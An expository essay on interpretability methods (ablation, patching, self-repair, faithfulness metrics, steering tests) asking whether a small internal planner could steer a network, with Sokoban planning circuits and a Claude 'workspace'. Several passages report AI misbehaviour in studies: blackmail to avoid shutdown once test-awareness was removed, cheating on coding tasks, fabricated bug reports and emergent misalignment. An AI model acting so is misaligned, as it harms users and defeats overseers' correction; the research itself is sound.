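Even if they are right, averaging removes only the errors that differ between layers and keeps whatever the layers share. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups with different functions and average within each group. To illustrate this, they gave a language model the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" with the landmark's name corrupted, then restored the original activity one place at a time. Restoring it in either of two groups of layers helped bring back the answer "Seattle". The earlier group seems to retrieve facts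 about the Space Needle, and the later one seems to extract the city.

The robot's six planner blocks could be a group of this kind, although the dilution argument assumed they were six steps of one search. If each block proposed a route to room 12 with its own small mistakes, averaging would cancel the mistakes and keep the destination. Deleting one block would hardly matter, but changing the target in all six could send the robot somewhere else.

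### What tolerance to deletion leaves open

The deletion experiments show that many blocks are dispensable on average inputs, but leave open whether a block or group of blocks can steer on particular ones. If the robot's planner matters on only one trip in 100, deleting it lowers the success rate by at most one percentage point, which a small test could easily miss. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect of skipping a layer, rather than the average, because the model might need some later layers only rarely. Other components can also partly compensate for a deleted one, which makes it look less important than it was.

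Deleting a planner can also fail to show that it steers the robot. Without the planner, the robot's heuristics may still take it to room 12, even if changing the intact planner's target would have sent it to room 30.

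## How to measure what one circuit controls

To find out what part of a network does, researchers who study circuits usually run the network on an input, alter the activity of a few chosen components partway through, and let the rest of the network carry on from there. Deleting a whole block is cruder because it changes much more at once. What researchers can conclude depends largely on what they substitute for the original activity.

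### Removing and replacing activity

An ablation removes or neutralizes a component to see what changes. The simplest version, zero ablation, sets the component's activity to zero. Suppose one neuron in the delivery robot's network has an activity of 8 before a left turn and 12 before a right turn. During training, later blocks only received values near 10 from this neuron. Setting it to zero removes the information about the turn, but it also gives those blocks an input they never received in training, and the robot may make mistakes for that reason alone.

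Mean ablation sets the neuron to its average over many inputs, which is 10 if left and right turns are equally common. Resample ablation replaces the neuron's value with its value from a run on another input. The replacement is always a value the neuron actually takes, but it can happen to match the original value, so researchers repeat the test with many inputs and average the results.

Activation patching also copies activity from one run into another, usually with a carefully chosen pair of inputs. One input might give the robot room 12 as its destination and the other room 30, with everything else the same. If copying a component's activity from the second run into the first moves the output toward room 30, the component carries information about the destination.

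Patching can't detect information that is the same in both runs. If rooms 12 and 30 are on the same floor, patching will miss any component that represents the floor. Gao and colleagues found this problem in one of their Python tasks. Both programs in each pair used the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copies the name.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) use definitions from the study of causation to separate a component's own contribution to the output from the effect of later components responding to it. The total effect is the change in the output when one component changes and everything after it responds. The direct effect is the change in the output when that component changes but every other component keeps its original value. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the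 component keeps its original value but later components take the values they would have had after the change.

The robot's planner could have almost no direct effect on the wheels, because blocks 24 to 40 turn its target into movements. Its total effect could still be large enough to change the robot's route completely. McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 32-layer language model, where ablating early layers had large total effects although those layers had almost no direct effect. A small direct effect is therefore not evidence that a component has little control.

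A component's direct effect on a language model's output is easy to calculate. The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the word more probable. Apart from a final rescaling, each logit is the sum of contributions from all the components, so a component's direct effect on a logit is the amount it adds.

### A circuit that picks the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-studied circuit in a language model. The researchers examined how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. The difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size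 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other.

For mean ablation, the researchers averaged activations over sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name occurs twice but kept the grammar. They also used path patching, which changes a head's activity only along chosen routes to later components. They first found the heads that directly affect the output, then the heads that affect those, and worked backward to the input.

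The resulting circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has already appeared. Others, which Wang and colleagues call S-Inhibition Heads, use this information to turn attention away from "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name to the output. A few heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to make the model less confident when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. One was faithfulness, meaning whether the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87 percent of the full model's.

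A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses. If a model has two copies of the same mechanism and either is enough, a circuit with one copy is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Researchers can detect this by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then checking whether the two still perform alike. The gap |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of components in the circuit, where F is the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the full model. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues could only test a sample. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for the worst case found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the intact model's logit difference.

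A circuit is minimal if every part of it is needed. For each component, Wang and colleagues found a situation in which removing it changed the result by at least 1 percent of the original difference.

A circuit can do better on one criterion and worse on another. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads described below or the heads that oppose the answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But it was much easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

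A better reason to trust their account is that it predicted a mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, although these heads do most of the name copying in the intact model. Other heads, which Wang and colleagues named Backup Name Mover Heads, had taken over the copying. These heads normally copy the name weakly or not at all.

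Researchers call this self-repair. Suppose the full model has a score of 4.0, and one head directly contributes 2.5 of it. Without that contribution, the score should be 1.5. But later layers respond to the ablation by adding 1.5, and the measured score is 3.0. The ablation lowered the score by 1.0, which suggests that the head supplies 25 percent of it, but its direct share was 62.5 percent. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount of repair as

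self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the measured change and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. In the example, this is −1.0 − (−2.5) = 1.5.

McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later components restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Self-repair occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which disables random units during training. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout was why models learn to compensate.

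Some of the repair occurs because ablating a component also stops later components from counteracting it. Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to small sets of neurons, which vary from prompt to prompt.

Another source is the final rescaling. The model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size before computing the logits. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the divisor shrinks and every remaining contribution grows. If the divisor falls by about 2 percent, a logit of 15 rises by 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this a rough indication.

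They found self-repair across ordinary text in several families of models, but its size varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They concluded that a single explanation was unlikely. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that later components always oppose the signal by a fixed proportion, and that different kinds of ablation merely remove different amounts of the signal. If so, the response should change linearly with the amount removed, and it did for 68 of the 81 downstream directions they examined in four models. However, they tested only one kind of task, and a linear response seems to fit constant opposition better than it fits a head that starts copying names only when other heads stop.

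Layers also oppose one another without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When the researchers doubled the earlier layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

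Self-repair is a manageable problem for finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that researchers only need to know whether a component matters, and partial repair rarely hides a very important one. Self-repair is a more serious problem for measuring how much of the output a planner controls, because the drop after ablation can be far smaller than the planner's normal contribution.

### How far to trust faithfulness scores

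The 87 percent figure for the name circuit also depends on how researchers measure it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices involved in such a test, including whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

They then retested the name circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis ablates connections and respects the circuit's word positions, and its median score was well over 100 percent. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave a much higher result than averaging first. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few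 reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the divisor, the full model's logit difference, is close to zero.

Part of the disagreement is about what the circuit is supposed to do. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network, built from a known program, that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection has to be in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this network, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the correct circuit was defined using the same ablation as the methods.

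A faithfulness score is meaningful only together with the ablation and the set of inputs used to compute it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats these as two separate sources of instability. The inputs can matter a great deal. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on one word order of the name task scored −0.12 on that word order and 0.20 on the other. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), the error on a single input was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections and around 80 for a larger circuit, although adding connections should reduce the error.

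The main attempt at a common standard is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced with fixed tasks, models and pairs of inputs. They define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅))/(m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with everything ablated. They measure f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them. One score is the average of f, which rewards finding components that help. Another is the average distance between f and 1, which rewards matching the model, including any parts that hurt performance.

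On the name task in GPT-2, random circuits had an average distance of 0.75 from the full model, and the best methods came within 0.02 or 0.03. On difficult science questions in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the best method got no closer than 0.18. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. The best method scored 0.81 on that model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means ranking every connection in the circuit above every connection outside it.

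Later that year, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported that combining several methods, and filtering out components with unstable effects, worked particularly well on this benchmark. *CircuitKIT* (2026) evaluates circuits in six ways. But even if researchers agree on how to calculate faithfulness, the score may not identify the better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size found by the same method, and the one with the higher faithfulness score sometimes did worse on new examples. In one setting, choosing the higher-scoring circuit in those cases lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. None of the benchmark's four tasks requires planning toward a goal, so it is also unclear how well these methods would find a planner.

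### Why a necessary part may not steer

Even a perfect ablation would measure only necessity, meaning whether the network needs a component to perform well. A network can need a component even if that component selects nothing. The clearest cases are "super weights", individual parameters whose removal can leave a language model unable to produce sensible text. The text fails on every subject, so the damage doesn't show that the parameter decides what the text is about.

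If a super weight steered the model, changing its value should produce a different coherent behaviour. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) tested a related idea by training only these weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and freezing the rest. This failed, as the title indicates. The result fits the idea that the model depends on these weights but isn't steered by them, though it doesn't rule out steering, since training can fail for many reasons.

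A component can also steer without being necessary. If the robot has a backup planner that starts whenever the first one is inactive, ablating the first changes nothing. But if the first planner is active with a different target, the backup may stay off and the robot may go somewhere else. Rushing and Nanda suggest a mechanism that would work this way, in which an early head does a job and leaves a signal that the job is done, and later heads able to do it act only if the signal is missing.

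The name circuit also shows why steering and direct effect can differ. The Name Mover Heads write the answer by copying whichever name they attend to. Earlier heads largely determine which name that is, without writing it to the output themselves. Wang and colleagues showed this by replacing the activity of the heads that detect the repetition with activity from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position. The logit difference fell by at least 88 percent as much as it did when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. When they changed the names but kept the positions, it fell by less than 8 percent as much as it did with the S-Inhibition patch, which indicates that the heads were mainly passing on the repeated name's position.

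### Changing the target

We can test for steering, as defined, by changing a circuit's target, keeping everything else the same, and counting how often behaviour follows the new target. Mueller and colleagues use almost the same procedure, which they call an interchange intervention, to check whether a set of directions in a network represents a particular variable. They write a simple model of how the network might work, change the variable in that model and the matching activity in the network, and count how often the two give the same output.

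For example, a network that adds 17 and 25 may represent the 1 that carries into the tens column. Adding 30 and 47 needs no carry, so if researchers copy the "no carry" activity from the second sum into the first, the network should answer 32 instead of 42. When researchers used the best layer and a method trained to find the directions that represent the carry, Llama gave the predicted answer 65 percent of the time and Gemma, a smaller model, 35 percent. Either the models don't add in quite this way or the method didn't fully isolate the carry.

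The results were better on multiple-choice science questions, where Mueller and colleagues replaced the activity that represents the position of the right answer with the corresponding activity from another question. If the right answer to that other question was second in the list, the model should choose the second option in the original question. Llama gave the predicted answer 84 percent of the time and Gemma 88 percent, again in the best layer. This small piece of activity selects the outcome, although it doesn't involve any search for a plan.

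To apply the test to the delivery robot, researchers would record the planner's activity when someone requests room 30. They would then copy only the part that represents the target into runs where someone requests room 12. They would repeat this at every step, because the planner might otherwise restore the original target, and let everything after the planner respond normally. They would also need runs without the change, and runs with an equally large change in a random direction, to check whether any change of that size sends the robot off course.

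Suppose that in the unchanged runs the robot always goes to the charger when its battery is low and to room 12 otherwise. The following invented results show what the researchers might find after they change the target.

| Context | Trips | To room 30 | To room 12 | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar route | 900 | 90 | 801 | 9 |
| Corridor blocked | 80 | 72 | 4 | 4 |
| Battery low | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

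The robot follows the new target on 162 of 1,000 trips, or about 16 percent, but it does so on 90 percent of trips when a corridor is blocked. On familiar routes the heuristics mostly determine where it goes, and when the battery is low the charging rule always does. The average over all trips depends mainly on how often each situation occurs in the test, so the planner can look weak because few trips had a blocked corridor.

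The last column needs a closer look, because steering only requires the outcome to change with the target. If the nine trips on familiar routes all ended in the same wrong room, the planner might be steering through later blocks that misread its target. If they ended all over the building, the change probably just disrupted the robot. The 20 trips to the charger don't count as steering, since the robot would have gone there anyway.

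Researchers should also choose carefully which trips to include. Mueller and colleagues exclude inputs that the model gets wrong before any intervention, which makes sense when the aim is to explain correct answers. But if a planner has a harmful target, the important trips may be those on which the robot does something unexpected.

When behaviour doesn't follow the new target, the heuristics may have outweighed the planner, but the researchers may also have changed the wrong directions or changed them too little. Researchers sometimes have to amplify a feature to as much as ten times its normal maximum before a model's behaviour changes, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that corrections by the next layer may be the reason. Testing the same change in different contexts helps to separate these explanations. If the change redirects the robot when a corridor is blocked but not on familiar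 routes, the researchers have evidently found the target, and the failure is stronger evidence that the heuristics outweigh the planner on those routes. Versions of this test already exist for networks that play Sokoban or solve mazes, where researchers can check a plan against the moves that follow.

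## Small changes that redirect a whole model

A small planner can steer a large language model only if the model has places where a small change alters much of what it does. Researchers can look for such places before anyone finds a planner. They make a small change, either by further training or by editing the model's activity while it runs, and see how far the effects spread. Broad effects show that such a place exists, but they don't show that a planner inside the model uses it, because the researchers or their training procedure chose the change.

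### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can also make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced it by training only a tiny addition to the model, called an adapter.

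An adapter leaves the model's own weights unchanged and adds a correction to some of its weight matrices. In the smallest kind, which has rank 1, a matrix W becomes

W + s·baᵀ,

where a and b are lists of numbers that training adjusts and s is a fixed scale. The correction measures how well the incoming activity matches a, and adds a corresponding amount of b to the output. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

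*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses a single adapter of this kind on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, trained on risky financial advice, which had produced the strongest misalignment in the earlier experiments. The adapter has a scaling factor of 256, compared with 64 for a larger version of rank 32, so a change to few parameters isn't necessarily weak. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that training one misaligned adapter of rank 32 took only 20 to 75 minutes on a single graphics processor.

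A part can affect the whole model without steering it, as super weights do. A misaligned model is a better candidate for steering if its answers stay coherent and follow a new pattern. Even then, the adapter is a heuristic, because it contains no search and only responds to one pattern by pushing in one direction. The search happened during training, when gradient descent chose the adapter's a and b. If a fixed reaction like this can redirect a model, a planner would have to compete with heuristics for influence over it.

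### Adding a direction while the model runs

Researchers can get related effects without changing any weights. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in the residual stream that correspond to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only an ordinary-language description of the trait. It subtracts the average of one group of activations from the average of a contrasting group. Adding a multiple of the vector to the residual stream strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. Researchers can also use the vector to monitor the trait without changing it, or combine several vectors. One project made ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions.

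A vector for a trait doesn't always steer the model toward a particular outcome. A vector for extraversion might change the tone of every answer without changing the advice, while one for malice could change the outcome too.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) examines both which vector to add and when to add it. A base model is trained only to predict text, while a thinking model is trained further to reason at length before answering. The experiment runs the thinking model's text through the base model and finds where the two disagree about the next token (a word or word fragment). It then trains a vector for each kind of reasoning step, together with a small network that sets the vector's strength, to move the base model's predictions toward the thinking model's. The vectors act at about 37 percent of the base model's depth.

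The base model writes every token of a new answer, but a classifier taken from the thinking model decides when to add each vector. The argument is that if this hybrid performs as well as the thinking model, then the thinking model mainly learned when to use abilities the base model already had. This timing could matter a great deal in a long chain of thought, because one added step can change everything the model writes afterwards. However, the classifier recognizes situations and doesn't compare plans, and its decisions come from the separate training that produced the thinking model.

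### A controller inside the residual stream

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment to a small part directing a large set of habits. The Google team trained small networks to predict the next move of agents that visit coloured squares in a set order. One environment is a seven-by-seven grid with eight colours and four walls. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant" has to walk between the squares by applying force at its eight joints.

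The training data never specify which colour an agent is heading for, but inferring that colour helps a network predict the next move. In a six-layer network trained on the grid, a simple classifier identified the current subgoal from the residual stream with 30 percent accuracy in the earlier layers and about 50 percent from the middle layers on.

Kobayashi and colleagues then froze the network and trained a controller for each subgoal. The controller changes the stream at one layer from e to e + Ue, where U is a matrix. When the researchers switched the controllers on in the right order, the agent had a high success rate on sequences that were longer than any in the training data and combined subgoals in new ways.

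The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although the subgoal was still easy to read close to the end. By the last layers, the network has probably turned most of the subgoal into a particular move, so it is too late to change the record of the subgoal there. This fits the finding by Csordás and colleagues that the first half of a language model influences later computation more than the second half does.

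Those controllers relied on the researchers to label the subgoals. The next version uses a second network, which learns to produce the controllers without labels. It represents the current subgoal as a code z of only eight numbers, which a decoder turns into U. At each step, the network proposes a new code z̃ and updates the old one by

zₜ = βz̃ₜ + (1 − β)zₜ₋₁.

A β near 0 keeps the old code, and a β near 1 replaces it with the new code. After training, β stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped to about 1 when the agent changed subgoals, even though the training data didn't mark those moments.

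Kobayashi and colleagues also ran something close to the steering test. They collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a square, then inserted them in the middle of other runs. With a code for blue, the ant reached its new target 36 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent without it. For a sequence of two squares that never occurred in training, the rate rose from 10 to 24 percent. The codes steer the ant, but most runs failed to reach the new target. Some may have failed because the codes came from a noisy sampling process, and others because the frozen network kept to its existing course.

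In the last stage, a small one-layer network learned from reward which code to choose. It took the frozen network's activity as input and picked a new code whenever the switch allowed one. In the grid, the reward came only after the agent had visited 12 colours in order. These formed six subgoals of two colours each, drawn from four possible subgoals. Picking subgoals at random would give the right sequence once in 4,096 (4⁶) attempts if the agent always carried them out. Sampling individual moves from the pretrained network succeeded only about once in a million attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the moves failed to learn the task within a million episodes, while the network that chose codes reached a high success rate.

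This is good evidence that a small component can set the goals for a much larger network that supplies the movements. But the component doesn't have to search while it runs. Reward training may have given it a fixed rule for choosing the next code, in which case the optimization happened during training.

The experiment also depended on freezing the larger network. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together to imitate the agents, the controller usually switched only once, at the start, and later training on reward had almost no success. Ordinary training does not freeze the heuristics while a planner develops, so this failure is a reason not to assume that such an arrangement would arise by itself. But this was only one kind of joint training, and the researchers caution that their tasks were simple and controlled. They did not test language models.

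### A small workspace in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They borrowed the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience, where it means a small store of information that many specialized brain processes can use.

To find something similar in Claude, they measured how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

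J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(layer),

where h is the content of the stream. Combining J with the model's output step gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the stream in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the activity that a few of these directions can describe the J-space.

The J-space has the properties of a workspace only between about 38 and 92 percent of the model's depth. About 25 of its directions are typically active there at once, and they account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's activity. Several directions can represent one idea, so the number of separate ideas is smaller. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at a time.

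Although the J-space is small, it has a large effect on some answers. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without naming it. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap gave the answer that fit the new concept 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

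Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with the rest of the activity, because other records of the spider might have worked as well. They found the average activity for each hidden concept without using J, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part typically explained 10 to 15 percent of the variation. Exchanging it redirected the answer on 61 percent of 90 questions, while exchanging the much larger outside part redirected 28 percent. That fell to 6 percent when they also held the concept's J-space values fixed. This is direct evidence against the dilution argument's main assumption, that a part's control can be judged by its share of the activity.

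One change can also affect many kinds of answer. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent the model gave. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) attributes this to the unusually dense connections of J-space patterns. In some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from or write to these patterns as do so with ordinary ones.

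The control is far from complete. Such exchanges produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. When Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of the exchanges, the count rose to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the exchange. The model may handle those concepts outside the J-space, or its representation of them may not match the direction for a single token.

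### What runs without the workspace

Much of the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted it.

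They then removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, apart from those for words the model was about to produce. In the most severe version, accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell to nearly zero. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. But the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams, at judging sentiment and at finding answers in a passage. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text.

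So a planner that controlled the J-space could redirect much of the model's silent reasoning, but many practised responses would continue as before. Whether that amounts to control of the whole model depends on the task.

A small edit to the J-space can change a model's behaviour in a safety test. In one such test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and receives information that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. It never tried blackmail in 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the J-space directions for 28 words and fragments, such as "fake" and "fictional", which indicate that the model represents the situation as a test. After this edit, it tried blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (about 7 percent), behaviour that the original test had missed.

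Training can also act through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for one. They tested it without interruptions, on reports about software bugs that an agent had fabricated. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although the training included no examples of honest reports. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a test of deception in assigned roles, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 such directions raised it only to 0.23.

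The J-space may also be involved in emergent misalignment. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. On ordinary coding requests, its J-space contained words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the answer, while an unmodified model's contained almost none. They did not test whether removing the directions for these words stopped the bad behaviour, so the words could be a by-product of the misalignment.

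### Who chooses what the workspace contains

In these edits and training runs, people or gradient descent supplied the new content, but the J-space also fills without intervention, and later computations use what it contains. When Claude continued a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the J-space held "fight" before the second line began, and that line ended with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" in the J-space made the line end with "morning light" instead, so the planned word determined an earlier word in the line as well as the rhyme.

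This is closer to a planner that steers, because the model supplied the original target itself. But it isn't clear that the model searched for that target. It could have compared several rhymes and chosen "fight", or a heuristic could have produced "fight" as a common rhyme for "night". Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space, and they warn that a harmful behaviour could bypass the J-space after enough practice. To show that a planner controls the J-space, researchers would have to trace the planned word back to the circuit that wrote it and check whether that circuit compares alternatives.

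## Planning circuits found inside trained networks

The most detailed studies of a planner inside a trained network use Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player must push every box in a walled grid onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

Researchers used reinforcement learning to train networks to play Sokoban. The reward was 10 points for solving a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step. The researchers did not build in the rules of the game or a search procedure. The design, which they call DRC, has three layers. Each layer holds 32 grids of numbers, called channels, whose squares correspond to the squares of the board. The network runs all three layers three times before each move and carries the contents of the channels over to the next move. One such network has about 1.3 million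 parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small.

### Reading and changing a plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict one fact from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave it, and in which direction. Another predicted from which side the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes given only the board.

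The predictions, when drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the network began with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation.

To test whether the plans had any effect, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move to the first square of the long one. The table gives the share of levels that the agent solved by the long route after these edits and after edits of similar size in random directions.

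| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan therefore controls the route. But both routes solve the level, so these edits changed the plan without changing the goal. They are weaker evidence about the goal than a test that gave the network a different target.

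### How the plan grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of a separately trained DRC network's algorithm from its weights. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels store paths, and they could read the plan from these channels without a probe. If a "down" channel has a high value at some square, a box on that square will go down. A plan to push a box down twice and then right twice appears as two high values in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel.

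The network builds a path from both ends. Its first weights respond to the colours of boxes and targets and put high values on the squares next to them. Three-by-three sets of weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then copy a high value to the next square. Some kernels extend the path straight ahead and others turn it. One group extends paths forward from the boxes while another extends them backward from the targets, until the two meet. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't go straight.

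Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which stop a path from growing through them. The kernels also copy these negative values back along the path, which erases a route that has hit a dead end. In one level, a path growing backward from the target went up from a junction, turned right and ran into a wall. The negative value spread back and weakened the upward route at the junction. The other branch then grew and joined the path from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept a plan that led through the wall.

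They repeated this edit at dead ends across 512 levels. It prevented the erasure 85 percent of the time in channels for distant moves and 49 percent of the time in channels for imminent ones. The second figure may be lower because negative values in those channels also serve other purposes, such as choosing between paths.

The network has to choose between paths when two of them leave the same square in different directions. The channels for imminent moves inhibit one another, so a slightly stronger path quickly suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good paths, removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both paths active. Channels for distant moves are not involved in this inhibition, so the network can store a later push across a square that another box has to cross first.

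The network then has to turn the chosen box path into moves for the agent. Other channels copy the path, shifted to the squares from which the agent will push, and compute the agent's route to the box. Four channels, one for each direction, pick out the step at the agent's current square. Another four spread that step across the whole grid, and the last layer turns it into a move. When the network receives the next image of the board, the agent's new position erases the step just taken.

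Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while erasing the same number of randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent.

Editing channels could also make the agent take a different next move. This worked 99.7 percent of the time in the four channels that spread the move across the grid, and 86.3 percent of the time in the channels for box paths. But the four channels only pass on a decision, as the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 do.

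### What the Sokoban network optimizes

The network appears to have something like an internal objective. Targets produce positive values, obstacles produce negative ones, and the network selects the path with the stronger values. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these values to a value function, which estimates how good an action is in a given situation.

This internal objective differs from the reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 points for every step, so training favours short paths, but the values in the channels don't reflect a path's length. The network usually chooses short paths only because it builds paths a few squares at a time and a short one connects first. To show this, the researchers gave it two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer path, whose values arrived more strongly. When the longer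 path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. In ordinary levels, the objective and the reward mostly favour the same path, so the difference does little harm.

In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues presented the network as "a mesa-optimizer model organism". A model organism is a simple system that researchers study to learn about more complicated ones. In their slides, they claim only that the network has "sort of a value function". This caution is reasonable because, although the network compares paths, the winner depends partly on which path grows faster.

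The objective is therefore spread across the planner. The first weights make the targets attract paths, and the way the paths grow and compete determines which one is preferred. There is no single stored objective to overwrite, but changing which squares attract paths should change where the boxes go.

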